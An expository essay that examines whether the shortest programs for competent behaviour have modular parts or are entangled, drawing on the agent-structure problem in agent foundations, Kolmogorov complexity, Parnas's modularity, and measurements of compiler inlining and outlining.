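# Interface overhead, and whether the shortest programs are entangled or modular

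## The question and the terms it needs

Interface overhead is the part of a program's length, or of the resources it uses to run, that goes into the boundaries between its parts rather than the work those parts do. It includes the names by which one part refers to another, the arguments they pass, the formats of their messages, and general features that no caller ever uses. Programmers willingly accept this overhead. *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) lists the benefits they hope for: separate groups can write the parts with little need to talk, and programmers can change one part drastically without touching the others and study the system one part at a time. None of these benefits makes a program shorter, which raises the question of how the shortest programs are structured, and whether the shortest program that acts competently in the world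 would have recognisable parts at all.

Two different programs could control a robot that carries post around an office building. The first has a map, which lists the rooms and corridors that adjoin each other, and a route-finder, a general search routine that takes a start and a destination and returns a list of turns. The route-finder reaches the map only through a call such as neighbours(room). The second program is a long list of rules like "at the east stairwell, turn left for any room numbered above 40", each of which mixes information about the building's layout with the choice of route. If both programs make the robot take the same turn in every situation, which is shorter? The first needs code for the call, for the format of the replies, and for a search routine that would work equally well in buildings the robot will never enter. The second needs none of that code, but it may mention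 the east stairwell in dozens of rules.

### Where the question arose

The two robots behave the same way but differ in structure. *Agent-Structure Problem*, an index page on the online forum LessWrong, gives the general question as whether systems that behave like agents must also have an internal structure that makes them agentic. Dovetail, a research group in agent foundations (the mathematical study of what an agent is), calls this a "pre-formal conjecture" in *Agent structure problem* and traces its place in the field to a short 2019 post by Scott Garrabrant. Dovetail thinks either answer would be useful. If agent-like behaviour does imply agent-like structure, one could put a bound on how agentic a trained machine-learning system is from its outside behaviour. If it does not, there could be reliable and capable systems with no agent inside, which should be less dangerous.

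Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture, and said that neither term had a definition. By architecture he meant something like a world model, a goal, and a search over possible outputs for one that the model predicts will lead to the goal. A world model is the part or property of a system from which one can predict the consequences of actions. A giant lookup table stores an action for every possible input, so it can copy any agent's behaviour without an agent-like architecture. Garrabrant did not accept it as a direct counterexample, because perhaps only something with agent-like architecture could have filled in the table.

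Planning researchers had long worried about the size of such tables. Ginsberg (1989), in *Universal Planning*, considered a robot with $n$ independent yes-or-no sensors, which can face $2^n$ situations, and $a$ primitive actions that it can take in any combination. There are $(2^a)^{2^n}$ complete plans for such a robot, but at most $16^g(g+n)^{2g+a}$ circuits of $g$ two-input gates. For there to be at least as many circuits as plans, $g$ has to be on the order of $2^n$, so a typical plan needs a circuit that grows exponentially with the number of sensors. Ginsberg concluded that an agent cannot store its response to every situation and must often do some thinking at run time, so the stored instruction should be "invoke the planner". He also noticed that the same count applies to planners, since a computer that runs a planner is itself a collection of gates. He believed, however, that our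 environment behaves predictably enough for a machine to work out what to do, as people do. Anyone who hopes for a short competent program needs some belief of this kind.

Wentworth (2022), in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, made the structural side of the question much more precise. He starts with a system that robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small region of their possible states. He hopes to show that such a system very probably contains a world model and a search process, with a probability that approaches 1 as the system's size or optimising power grows. By search he means a planner, a subsystem that takes in a goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that achieves it or scores well on it. It need not try every action. The planner is structural because it interacts with the rest of the system only through this exchange, its API (the fixed set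 of calls by which one piece of software uses another). In statistical terms, the goal and the plan form a Markov blanket, which means that once you know both, the planner's inner state carries no further information about anything outside it, apart from stray noise. The world model needs the same sort of boundary. It takes in observations and answers the planner's queries, though Wentworth leaves the form of those queries open.

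This standard is demanding because Wentworth does not accept a proof that a system merely behaves as if it had a model. The rule-driven post robot fails the test however well it delivers. Not all readers agreed that good agents must pass it. Alex Flint replied with an example of an agent that interleaves modelling and planning and in the long run reaches the same plan.

In 2024 a team at AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, tried to turn the question into mathematics. Alex Altair, who led it, wrote up a loose formalism in which policies and environments take turns. A policy is a rule that maps what a system has observed to what it does next. Put each policy $\pi$ into each environment of some class, let it run for $t$ steps, and give it a single score, $\mathrm{perf}(\pi,t)$, for how well it did across all of them. Then keep only the policies that do well enough and are short enough:

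$$\mathrm{POL}(t,r,n)=\{\pi : \mathrm{perf}(\pi,t)\ge r \ \text{ and } \ \mathrm{len}(\pi)\le n\}$$

The threshold $r$ removes incompetent policies, and the length cap $n$ is meant to remove lookup tables. A lookup table needs a row for every sequence of observations, so with one-bit observations it needs $2^t$ rows after $t$ steps, or about a billion after thirty. If the cap is too tight, no competent policy passes, so Altair keeps $n$ at least as large as the length of some policy that really is an agent. He wants a theorem that would assign every policy a degree of agent structure between 0 and 1, and would show that any policy that passes the filter scores close to 1, and closer as the runs lengthen and performance approaches the ideal. Nobody has defined that degree of structure, and Altair allowed that a whole family of policies might perform perfectly and have none of it.

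Altair's argument depends mainly on the assumption that if a table has a shorter equivalent, the structure of the compression becomes the structure of the shorter policy. That seems right as far as it goes, because a short program can only replace a long table by exploiting some regularity in it. But the assumption doesn't specify which regularity. In a maze without loops, "keep to the left wall" is short and always succeeds, yet it uses no map or plan. Altair uses this case to argue for a varied class of environments. The case also shows that a policy can be short and successful without having agent structure.

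Harwood (2025), in *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, worked out how much the length cap does by itself. Suppose a table has $N$ entries, counting inputs and outputs together, and that entry $i$ appears $n_i$ times. Even with the best possible code for the entries, the table takes at least

$$\sum_i n_i \log_2 \frac{N}{n_i}$$

bits, before anyone adds the program that searches it. Take a box that appears to append a thousand zeros to whatever string one feeds it. After 1,000 correct answers with no string repeated among the inputs and outputs, $N$ is 2,000 and the bound is about 22,000 bits. If the program in the box is shorter than that, it is not a lookup table. Harwood calls the result a very weak selection theorem, a selection theorem being a proof that selecting for some behaviour yields some structure. Commenters pressed him on programs that compute part of the answer and look up the rest,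 such as one that reduces a number to its last digit and then finds that digit's square in a table of ten rows. Harwood counts this as really computing the function. Hybrids of that sort pass the filter easily, and so do short programs with no planner in them.

More recent theorems concern information and establish little about structure. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* (December 2025) sets out the Touchette–Lloyd theorem. A policy can remove some of an environment's entropy without observing it, but for every further bit it removes, it needs at least one bit of mutual information with the environment. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) proves a more exact result. If nothing is known beforehand about an environment of $n$ states and $m$ actions, learning which deterministic policy is optimal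 for a given reward conveys $n\log_2 m$ bits about the environment. With 1,000 states and four actions, that is 2,000 bits. A table listing one action for each state has exactly this length, so it already holds all the information the theorem requires. Harwood and colleagues therefore make no claim about what form a world model takes. They also let the policy see the full state of the environment, a setting that Wentworth had ruled out as too simple to settle his question.

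### Description length and Kolmogorov complexity

The cap $n$ limits description length, the number of bits needed to write down an object or program in a fixed language. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object $x$, written $K(x)$, is the length of the shortest program that outputs $x$ on a fixed universal machine, which can imitate any other machine when given the right program. A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has a tiny $K$, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a $K$ of about a million. No algorithm computes $K$ for every string, though any compressor gives an upper bound.

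The definition of $K$ also applies to a policy, which is a function rather than a string. *K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead* gives the example of a function that sorts a list. Bubblesort, quicksort and mergesort are different programs that all represent this function, and the function's complexity is the length of the shortest program that represents it. $K$ is therefore a property of the behaviour. Because it is only a length, it does not show how the shortest program is organised.

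There may also be several candidates of nearly the same length. A near-shortest program is longer than the shortest one by a small, stated number of bits. *Toward Interoperability of Minimal Programs* describes two hypothetical programs for all of one's observations of a particular person. One simulates the person at the level of quantum fields, and the other models them in terms of beliefs, preferences and imperfect planning. If both were near-shortest, we could not choose between them by length.

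How much does all this depend on the machine? By the invariance theorem, for any two universal machines $U$ and $V$ there is a constant $c$ such that, for every $x$,

$$|K_U(x)-K_V(x)|\le c$$

The proof uses an interpreter for $V$ that runs on $U$. Putting this interpreter in front of the shortest $V$-program for $x$ gives a $U$-program for $x$ that is longer by the length of the interpreter. The same construction works in the other direction, and $c$ is the length of the longer interpreter, which does not depend on $x$.

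This hardly matters for a large object, but it may matter a good deal for an interface, because an interface is small. Suppose the shortest modular program for the post robot is 300 bits longer than the shortest mixed one on machine $U$, and that $c$ is 2,000. The theorem allows the order to reverse on $V$, which might, for instance, have a built-in search routine. Changing machines can add up to $c$ bits to one length and take up to $c$ bits off the other, so a claim about which program is shortest needs either a margin larger than $2c$ or a machine fixed in advance.

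### Modules, interfaces and three properties

A module is a part of a program that affects the rest only through a limited, specified channel. An interface is the channel between two modules, along with the conventions that fix what its messages mean. *Internal Interfaces Are a High-Priority Interpretability Target* suggests that two specialised modules working together inside a trained network will likewise come to use a consistent data format.

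Parnas's classic example is a small system that takes lines of text, forms every rotation of each line by moving words from the front to the back, and prints all the rotations in alphabetical order. He divided it into modules in two ways. The flowchart version has one module for each processing step, and all the modules work directly on tables in memory, with characters packed four to a machine word. In the information-hiding version, other modules reach the stored text only through a few functions, such as CHAR(r,w,c), which returns character c of word w in line r. No other module depends on how the characters are stored. Jackson (2026), in *modularity in software*, names two ways such a division can go wrong, and the rule-driven post robot has both problems: conflation, where one module holds two functions, and fragmentation, where one function is scattered over several modules.

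People who argue about compact agents tend to run together three properties that can come apart.

A program is modular in text if its text can be divided into parts joined by narrow interfaces. The source code of Parnas's information-hiding version is an example.

It is modular in operation if one can cut the running computation in that way, however the program is written. For example, the post robot might have two processors joined by a single cable. One holds the map, the other finds routes, and only queries about neighbouring rooms and the answers to those queries cross the cable. The computation divides cleanly at the cable even if the manufacturer ships all the software as one compressed file in which no reader could find separate parts.

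Something is shared if it is present once and several behaviours use it. The storage format in Parnas's flowchart version is shared but hardly separate at all, because changing how the characters are packed requires changing every module.

A program can easily have the textual property and lack the operational one. Parnas saw that constant calls to functions like CHAR would slow down the information-hiding version, and proposed that an assembler insert the body of each routine wherever the source calls it. The source code is still divided into modules, but in the assembled program the alphabetising instructions unpack characters directly, so there is no call at which to separate the two tasks. Parnas pointed out that the flowchart version and the information-hiding version could even be identical after assembly.

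Entangled means not modular. As with "modular", we need to say which level the term applies to, because a program can have modular text and still be entangled when it runs. This matters for the agent question because description length measures text, whereas Wentworth's Markov blanket is a property of a running system.

### Two arguments about the shortest program

A tight enough cap on length leaves only near-shortest programs. Two lines of argument lead to opposite expectations about what one would find in them. The argument for entanglement has these premises:

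1. A program built from modules spends bits on its interfaces: on names, arguments, message formats and generality that nothing uses.
2. Those bits do none of the work that produces the behaviour, so some other program produces the same behaviour without them.
3. The shortest program has no bits that a rewrite could save.

It follows that the shortest program for a competent behaviour has no interfaces and interleaves its functions, so it would not contain a planner with a boundary around it.

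The argument for a shared planner starts from how much a competent agent has to do:

1. Competence over a wide range of goals and situations consists of many behaviours, and they draw on the same facts about the world and the same method of getting from a goal to an action.
2. Stating those facts and that method once is shorter than repeating them, provided that the number of uses exceeds a break-even count, above which one shared module is shorter than separate copies.
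3. For a competent agent the number of uses is far above that count.
4. A part with many users needs a common way for them to hand it a goal and take back a plan, which is to say an interface.

On this view, the shortest program contains one world model and one planner, and both are modules. Wentworth had compression arguments in mind when he expected agent structure to become more probable as systems grow.

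## What an interface costs, and when sharing code repays it

Both arguments rest on counting bits. They differ over whether the bits used for an interface are wasted, as the argument for entanglement holds, or let the program avoid repeating the same code, as the argument for a shared planner holds. Which argument applies depends on how long the interface is compared with the part behind it, and on how many places in the program use that part.

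### Where the bits go

When the post robot's route-finder calls neighbours(room), the call first has to name the module. If a program has $m$ modules and calls them about equally often, a name takes about $\log_2 m$ bits, which is 4 bits for 16 modules and about 10 bits for a thousand. If some modules are called much more often than others, a good code gives the common ones shorter names, and the average length falls. Adding a module also lengthens every reference in the program by about $1.44/m$ bits, which is a little under a tenth of a bit when $m$ is 16.

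The call then has to pass its arguments, in this case the room. Picking one of 32 available values takes 5 bits, so three such arguments take 15. Real machines add further overhead, because the caller and the routine must use the same locations for the arguments. Chabbi, Lin and Barik (2021), in *An Experience with Code-Size Optimization for Production iOS Mobile Applications*, examined the machine code of Uber's ride-hailing app, which has about two million lines of source. One very common two-instruction sequence copied a value from register x20 to register x0, then called swift_release, which records that the program holds one fewer reference to an object. The copy is there only because the calling convention requires the first argument to be in x0. This pair of instructions occurred 46,300 times, and a version that copied from x19 occurred another 21,800 times.

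When two modules store the same data in different formats, the program also needs code to convert between them. In Parnas's indexing program, the line-storage module packs four characters into each machine word, so its CHAR function has to unpack a character each time another module calls it. Because the conversion code is inside the module, it appears in the program once rather than at every call.

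When it finishes, the routine has to return control to the caller, put its result where the caller will read it, and leave the caller's other working values intact. In the Uber app, a sequence of four instructions that saves eight registers on entry to a routine appeared about 7,000 times, and the matching sequence that restores them appeared about as often. At four bytes per instruction, this one style of entry and exit took up roughly 224,000 bytes.

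Unused generality is harder to see, because it looks like ordinary code inside the module. Parnas gave his line-storage module functions for deleting lines and words, although no other module in his system deletes anything. He also had it jump to an error-handling routine whenever a caller broke its rules, which correct callers would never need. An interface can also guarantee too much. Parnas's rotation module guaranteed the order in which it would deliver the rotated lines, which he called a design error. Without that guarantee, the module could have produced the rotations in alphabetical order, leaving no work for the alphabetising module.

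### The break-even count

Some of these costs recur wherever the program uses the module: the name, the arguments, any conversion at the call, and the handling of the reply. Call their total $c$, the call cost. Others occur once, such as the code for entry and exit and the declaration of what the module accepts. Call their total $f$, the definition cost. Let $s$ be the length of the module's body and $n$ the number of places that use it. Writing the body out in full at every place costs $ns$. Writing it once and calling it costs $s+f+nc$. Sharing is therefore shorter when

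$$ns > s+f+nc, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad n > \frac{s+f}{s-c},$$

provided that $s$ exceeds $c$. If it doesn't, each call is at least as long as the code it replaces, and no number of uses will make up for that.

Suppose a call takes 20 bits and a definition adds 12. For a body of 100 bits, the threshold is $112/80 = 1.4$, so sharing saves bits if the body is used at least twice. For a body of 30 bits, the threshold is $42/10 = 4.2$, so sharing saves bits only if the body is used at least five times.

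| Uses | 100-bit body, copied | 100-bit body, shared | 30-bit body, copied | 30-bit body, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 132 | 30 | 62 |
| 2 | 200 | 152 | 60 | 82 |
| 3 | 300 | 172 | 90 | 102 |
| 4 | 400 | 192 | 120 | 122 |
| 5 | 500 | 212 | 150 | 142 |

With a single use, the copy has length $s$ and the module has length $s+f+c$, so the module makes the program longer by $f+c$, whatever the size of its body. A use here means a place in the program text. If one line of the post robot's program runs a route-finder a thousand times a day, $n$ is still 1, and the program would be shorter with the route-finder's code written directly into that line.

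For long bodies, two uses are enough to justify sharing whenever $s$ exceeds $2c+f$, which is 52 bits with these values. So the exact number of uses matters mostly for small pieces of code, and a large piece used in two or more places is nearly always worth sharing. The same inequality applies to a routine that a learning system adds to its library and to a planner that many behaviours call.

The formula slightly overstates the benefit of sharing because it assumes that every copy would be as long as the shared body. A body that serves many callers usually has to be more general than any one of them needs. If the generality adds $g$ bits, the threshold rises to $(s+g+f)/(s-c)$. With 50 bits of generality on the 100-bit body, the threshold is just over 2, so sharing shortens the program from the third use rather than the second. Individual copies can be much shorter still. If one caller only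 ever looks up the neighbours of the east stairwell, its copy can simply be the list of those neighbours. The proper comparison is between the shared version and the sum of the copies after each has been shortened to fit its caller, and those lengths are hard to know without doing the shortening.

### The same calculation inside a compiler

A compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions, makes this comparison thousands of times for one application. It can inline a routine, which means replacing a call with the routine's body. It can also outline code, which means moving a sequence of instructions that occurs in several places into a new routine and leaving a call at each place. LLVM, an open-source collection of compiler tools that Apple's compiler and many others use, does both.

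LLVM's *MachineOutliner.h*, the file that defines the outliner's bookkeeping, contains nearly the same break-even formula. Without outlining, the code takes up the number of occurrences times the size of the sequence in bytes. With outlining, it takes up the sum of the call overheads, plus the size of the sequence, plus a "frame overhead" for constructing the routine. The benefit is the number of bytes saved, or zero if outlining would make the code larger. The only difference from $ns-(s+f+nc)$ is that the call overhead $c$ may vary from place to place.

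To find repeated code, LLVM's *MachineOutliner.cpp* gives each distinct instruction a number, turning the program into a string of numbers. Each instruction that is unsafe to move gets a unique number, so it never matches another. The outliner then builds a suffix tree, an index of all the endings of the string, in which every repeated stretch appears as a branching point. By default, it creates a routine if doing so saves at least one byte.

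On iPhone processors, every instruction takes four bytes, including a call. A single repeated instruction therefore has $s=c$, so outlining it can never save space. Chabbi and colleagues found such repeats everywhere and did not outline them. The pair of instructions that copies a value and calls swift_release has $s=8$ and $c=4$. Its outlined routine consists of the copy and a jump to swift_release, which returns directly to the original caller, so $f$ is zero. The threshold is then 2, so two uses save nothing and three save four bytes. For 46,300 uses, the formula gives a saving of about 185,000 bytes. Sequences that end in a call or a return, for which $f$ is also zero, made up 67% of the candidates that would save space.

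In *Inlining for Size*, Lee, Hoag and Lanza (2022) ran the comparison in reverse, inlining a routine when its body plus $N$ calls takes more space than $N$ copies of the body. A routine with one call site always meets this condition, and such routines supplied most of the saving. Allowing up to three call sites improved it by only another 0.4%. *Inlining for Code Size Reduction* tests the one-call-site rule together with a method for finding calls where inlining lets the compiler simplify the code afterwards. On a standard set of small programs, these heuristics produced code 2.96% shorter on average than LLVM's C compiler did at its size-saving setting, and 11% shorter in the best case. That compiler already inlines many single-use routines, so these figures measure only the additional saving.

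In practice, $n$ can be hard to determine. Developers often compile large apps in pieces, and a compiler working on one piece has no count of a routine's callers in the others, whether there is one or fifty. Lee and colleagues added a summary of call counts across all the pieces, which made one large social app 2.8% smaller and a chat app 4.0% smaller.

### Inlining for speed and inlining for size

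Most inlining is meant to make programs faster, so a heavily inlined program is mostly evidence about what fast programs look like. It therefore gives limited support to the common analogy that optimisation dissolves modules, in which compilers merge the programmer's functions until a fully optimised program has no boundaries left. *MLGOPerf (2022)* says inlining is usually done because it removes the overhead of the call and lets optimisations that work within one routine cover the caller's code and the routine's code together. Done badly, it makes the program longer. *Smart Inlining through Function Splitting (2025)* likewise says that inlining eliminates the overhead of abstraction but that too much of it bloats the code. A compiler engineer's talk published by LLVM (2025) describes LLVM as generally tuned for performance rather than size.

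Theodoridis, Grosser and Su (2022), in *Understanding and Exploiting Optimal Function Inlining*, worked out which calls a compiler should inline to make the compiled code as short as possible. They drew each program as a graph, with routines as points and calls as lines, and labelled each line "inline" or "leave". A graph with $E$ calls has $2^E$ labellings, far too many to try. But if leaving certain calls in place splits the graph into separate pieces, one can find the best labels for each piece separately. By choosing calls that split the graph evenly, they cut the largest search from $2^{349}$ labellings to $2^{25}$, which let them search exhaustively on 1,135 files from SPEC2017, a standard benchmark suite.

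Even at its size-saving setting, LLVM inlined too much in 23.7% of cases. The shortest versions inlined some calls, but only along short chains. They might absorb a routine into its caller, but seldom also the routines that it called in turn. So a compiler built only to minimize code length keeps many of the boundaries between routines that a compiler built for speed would remove.

Theodoridis and colleagues then built a method that needs less computation and so can handle larger programs. It inlines one call at a time, compiles the result, and keeps the change if the program got shorter. On SPEC2017, it made programs 7% smaller on average than LLVM's own choices did, and 28% smaller at best. LLVM's own code shrank to about 85% of its former size after about two days of computing. The database program SQLite shrank to 89.7% when compiled for ordinary x86 processors, but only to 98.7% when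 compiled for WebAssembly, the instruction format that web browsers run. Part of this gap may come from how well LLVM's default choices already suited each target. Still, how much length a call adds depends on the language the program is compiled to.

The one-at-a-time method can go wrong because inlining either of two calls alone may shorten a program while inlining both lengthens it, or the reverse. The break-even formula has the same limitation, since it assesses each module as if the rest of the program were fixed. So does the inliner described in the 2025 LLVM talk, which tries each eligible call, runs the later optimisations, and measures the resulting change in the code instead of relying on LLVM's usual thresholds.

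### What outlining adds

Chabbi and colleagues wanted to shrink an app's code because Apple limits the size of apps that people can download over a mobile connection. They had found that exceeding the limit coincided with a 10% drop in installations. The normal build compiled each of the app's 476 modules separately and outlined repeated code only within each module. They instead merged the modules into a single program before generating machine code, then ran the outliner on the whole program five times. This reduced the code section by 23%, from 114.5 to 88.4 megabytes.

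The shorter program has many more routines than the longer one. The five rounds replaced 4.7 million stretches of code with calls to 259,000 new routines. On average, each new routine is used in about 18 places and is between three and four instructions long. Identifying one of 259,000 routines takes about 18 bits, which fits in a 32-bit call instruction.

Running the outliner five times on each module separately gave 100.5 megabytes, so 12 megabytes of the saving came from ignoring the programmers' module boundaries. Those boundaries had wasted space because each module kept its own copy of routines that other modules also contained. Chabbi and colleagues recovered the space by having modules share those routines, so the saving is not the support for entanglement that it first appears to be.

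Much of the repeated code was interface overhead. The most frequent patterns included the instructions that move an argument into the register where a routine reads it. The sequences that save and restore registers each appeared thousands of times. The outliner shortened this code by creating more routines, such as one that only moves the value in x20 and calls swift_release. Adding a routine can therefore save many of the bits used by an interface when that interface is repetitive enough, whereas the argument for entanglement is based on saving them by removing the interface.

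Chabbi and colleagues use a toy program to explain why the outliner runs five times. The sequence ABCD occurs five times in it and BCD occurs three more times, for a total of 29 instructions. Suppose that a call takes one instruction and there is no other overhead. Moving BCD into a routine X gives the largest immediate saving and leaves 16 instructions, with each ABCD now reduced to AX. A second pass moves AX into a routine Y, which itself calls X, and leaves 13 instructions. Repeated outlining therefore produces a hierarchy of routines that call other routines, even though it is guided only by code size. In the Uber app, the extra rounds accounted for 27% of the total saving.

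Merging whole functions saved very little. Merging identical functions saved less than 0.9%, and a method that also merged similar ones saved 2%. Almost all the savings came from fragments, and the outliner had to extract more than 100,000 different patterns to get 90% of the possible gain. The programmers had presumably shared most of the large units already. The longest repeat, 279 instructions in three places, was an exception produced by the compiler. An earlier stage had made three specialised copies of one routine for three callers, and the copies still had those instructions in common.

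Other programs have shrunk by similar amounts. The same technique cut the Linux kernel's code by 14% and that of Clang, LLVM's C compiler, by 25%. Liu, Farooq and colleagues (2023) list three approaches to shrinking mobile apps, which reduced the size of the binary, the file that holds an app's machine code and embedded data, by 12.6% to 18.4%. Chabbi and colleagues' saving on this measure was 17.6%. The baselines differ, so the ranking means little, but all three savings are substantial.

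An outlined routine is shared code, but it isn't much of a module. It works directly on whatever registers the surrounding code was using, which is largely why calling it adds so little overhead. It also need not correspond to any task a programmer would recognise. Uber's developers sometimes saw an outlined function's name at the top of a crash report and blamed the outliner, though none of the crashes were related to it. Someone who read only the shortened machine code would find plenty of reuse but would struggle to recover the app's 476 modules.

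Finding the best set of calls for a compiler to inline is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. The same is true of choosing the best sequences to outline. Outside the files that Theodoridis and colleagues searched exhaustively, the reported sizes are therefore only upper bounds on the smallest size that rearrangement could reach. A compiler also keeps the programmer's algorithms. It would never turn the post robot's map and route-finder into the list of mixed rules, or the other way round, even if that gave a much shorter program. The compiler results therefore show that sharing code gives shorter programs among rearrangements of a program that people wrote, but they don't show whether a completely different program with the same behaviour would be shorter.

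Shortening a program doesn't have a consistent effect on its running time either. Theodoridis and colleagues' shorter programs ran 3.6% slower on average. Chabbi and colleagues found that outlining slowed a set of small Swift programs by 1.6% on average, and one route-finding algorithm by 10.8%, but made the Uber app about 3.4% faster. They suggest that a smaller program puts less pressure on the processor's instruction cache, the fast memory that holds the instructions it is about to run. The app also has few heavily used loops in which extra calls would add up.

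### Modules in the source and in the product

Parnas's own concern was running time. He proposed that an assembler insert routines where the source calls them, which is a form of inlining for speed. Where insertion did not suit, he wanted the tool to use a specialised, efficient transfer of control. He accepted that the separation between modules might not be clear in the final code, so he wanted the machine to store several representations of the program, along with a program that maps between them. The runnable one, he wrote, "need only be used for running", so the modules stay in the source but can disappear from the runnable code.

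This remedy saves time at every call, but its effect on length varies. Inserting CHAR wherever the source uses it may well shorten the program, because the code that unpacks a character might be no longer than a call. Inserting a long routine in twenty places would make the program much longer. A compiler that minimises size therefore applies Parnas's remedy selectively and adds its own boundaries wherever they save bytes. A length cap on the product would favour those boundaries, but it would favour the ones Parnas recommended only where they also saved space, since he chose them to hide design decisions likely to change.

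## Does incompressibility make the shortest program entangled?

A compiler starts from a program that somebody has written, and may never come near the shortest program for the same behaviour. Algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in an object by the length of the programs that produce it, has a theorem that covers every shortest program, including those nobody will ever find. The argument for entanglement can use it like this:

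1. No description of a shortest program is shorter than the program itself by more than a constant number of bits.
2. Calling conventions and message formats that recur throughout a program are repetition, and repetition is compressible.
3. A shortest program therefore contains almost no repeated conventions or formats.
4. It is therefore entangled.

The conclusion about repetition is sound, but it doesn't imply entanglement, because a text without repetition can produce a computation that divides neatly into parts.

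### Why a shortest program is incompressible

Let $p$ be a shortest program for some output $x$, and let $q$ be any program that outputs $p$. Write $w$ for a fixed piece of code that runs the program after it and then runs whatever that program produced. Then $w$ followed by $q$ outputs $x$, and it has $|w|+|q|$ bits. Since no program for $x$ is shorter than $p$,

$$|w|+|q|\ge |p|, \qquad\text{so}\qquad |q|\ge |p|-|w|.$$

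The length of $w$ depends on the machine, not on $p$. If $w$ takes 40 bits and $p$ is a million bits long, every description of $p$ has at least 999,960 bits. *On the intelligibility of the universe* presents the argument as two computers in a row, where the first prints a program and the second runs it. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) proves a version in which one machine runs $p$ and another compresses it. The proof also extends to near-shortest programs. If $p$ is $d$ bits longer than the shortest program for $x$, a compressor can shorten $p$ by at most $d+|w|$ bits.

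This rules out much of what fills real software. For example, the Uber app contains thousands of identical copies of one sequence for entering a routine, which no shortest program of its size could contain.

Other kinds of overhead are not repetitive, so incompressibility doesn't exclude them. A program could contain the results of a thousand coin tosses that it never reads, and its text would be no easier to compress. The unused functions for deleting lines in Parnas's indexing system are also overhead of this kind. The shortest program doesn't contain them because removing them makes a program shorter without changing its behavior. A shortest program therefore has neither repetition nor unused code, but this leaves open whether it can still have modules.

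### A packed program that runs in modules

Suppose a program consists of 16 routines. Each has a 100-bit body and begins with the same 24-bit header, which specifies where the routine reads its arguments and writes its result. The bodies take 1,600 bits and the headers 384, for a total of 1,984.

A shorter program leaves out the headers and puts a 60-bit wrapper in front of the bodies. The wrapper holds one 24-bit copy of the header and a 36-bit loop. The loop writes the header into memory, appends the next 100-bit body, and repeats until all 16 routines are in place, then starts the first one. The new program has 1,660 bits, 324 fewer than before.

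When the loop finishes, the memory contains the original program, bit for bit. The same 16 routines then pass the same messages through the same headers, so the running computation still has the repeated interface even though the file no longer contains it.

With $n$ routines, headers written out in full take $24n$ bits, while the wrapper takes 60 bits for any $n$. The wrapper is shorter once there are three routines, and with a thousand it saves 23,940 bits. This is the same break-even calculation as for shared code, with the header as the shared body and calls that take no bits, because the loop determines where each header goes. A program that uses one convention everywhere therefore encodes that convention only about once.

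The bodies in this file are still stored one after another, so a reader who understood the loop could cut the text into 16 pieces. Stronger compression would make that impossible. If the bodies contain patterns of their own, one could compress them together with an adaptive code, in which the meaning of each bit depends on everything decoded so far. Changing one instruction in the third routine might then alter the rest of the file. The text of the file would be entangled, but the program would still be modular when it ran after unpacking. Unpacking takes time and memory, but description length doesn't include either.

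Some of the bits in an interface carry information that no loop can regenerate. If the 16 routines make 40 calls to one another, and each call names its target in 4 bits, those names take 160 bits. Unless the calls follow a pattern, the file has to contain the names in some form. Counting them as overhead requires showing another program that produces the same behaviour without those particular calls, and incompressibility gives no reason to expect one.

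One can pack an entangled program as easily as a modular one, so the toy case doesn't show that shortest programs are usually modular in operation. The theorem holds for every shortest program, whatever happens when it runs, so it can't be evidence for one structure over another.

Chaitin (2003), in *From Philosophy to Program Size*, gives a reason to doubt that we could settle the question by finding some shortest programs and inspecting them. He calls a program elegant if no smaller program in the same language has the same output, and considers a formal mathematical theory whose theorems an $N$-bit program can list. Suppose the theory could prove that some program longer than $N+c$ bits is elegant, where $c$ is the fixed size of a search routine. We could then write a program that searches the theory's proofs until it finds such a program, and runs it. This searcher would need only $N+c$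 bits, yet it would have the same output as a longer elegant program, which is a contradiction. We may be able to prove that a small program is elegant, but to prove the same of a program the size of a capable agent, we would need a theory with about as many bits as the program itself.

In one sense, incompressibility implies that the parts of a text have little to do with one another, which is the opposite of what "entangled" suggests. *Two heads are better than two tapes* states that long stretches of an incompressible string are themselves nearly incompressible, even given the rest of the string. If one half of a shortest program helped much in guessing the other half, the program would contain redundancy. The halves of a packed file can still depend on each other for their interpretation. For example, when a message is enciphered with a random key of the same length, the key and the ciphertext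 have no information in common, but neither reveals the message without the other.

### What it costs to join two parts

If incompressibility doesn't decide between the two structures, we can still ask how many bits a modular program must waste in the worst case. When one program follows another, the machine has to detect where the first one ends. It can do this if the programs are self-delimiting, meaning that no valid program is the beginning of another. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, describes a simple way to make any string self-delimiting, which is to put a prefix in front of it consisting of a row of zeros, one for each digit of the string's length, then a 1, then the length itself. For a string of a million bits, this prefix takes 39 bits. The standard theory requires all of the machine's programs to be self-delimiting, so $K(x)$ already means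 the length of the shortest self-delimiting program for $x$.

Joining is then nearly free. A fixed wrapper can run one program, run the next, and output both results, so

$$K(x,y)\le K(x)+K(y)+O(1),$$

where $O(1)$ stands for an amount that stays below some fixed number of bits, whatever $x$ and $y$ are. The cost needn't grow much with the number of parts either. A loop that runs $k$ programs in turn needs the number $k$, and *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* gives the cost of a number as at most $\log_2 k+2\log_2\log_2 k$ bits plus a constant. For ten thousand parts that is about 21 bits. This covers only putting parts side by side. If they exchange messages, the program also has to specify who sends what to whom.

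How much could a program save by describing two things together? The chain rule gives an exact answer, up to a constant:

$$K(x,y)=K(x)+K(y\mid x^*)+O(1).$$

Here $x^*$ is a shortest program for $x$, and $K(y\mid x^*)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces $y$ when it can consult $x^*$. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines the algorithmic mutual information of $x$ and $y$ as

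$$I(x;y)=K(x)+K(y)-K(x,y),$$

which is the number of bits that a joint description can save. If it is close to zero, no program of any structure produces both $x$ and $y$ for much less than the two lengths added together.

Suppose the shortest program for the post robot's map is 6,000 bits long and the shortest for its route-finder is 4,000. If the two have nothing in common, every program that outputs both has at least about 10,000 bits. If both contain the same 500-bit routine for handling lists, the total can fall to about 9,500, and sharing that routine may be enough to reach that length. A common message format has the same effect, because it is mutual information between the two modules and a joint description can state it once.

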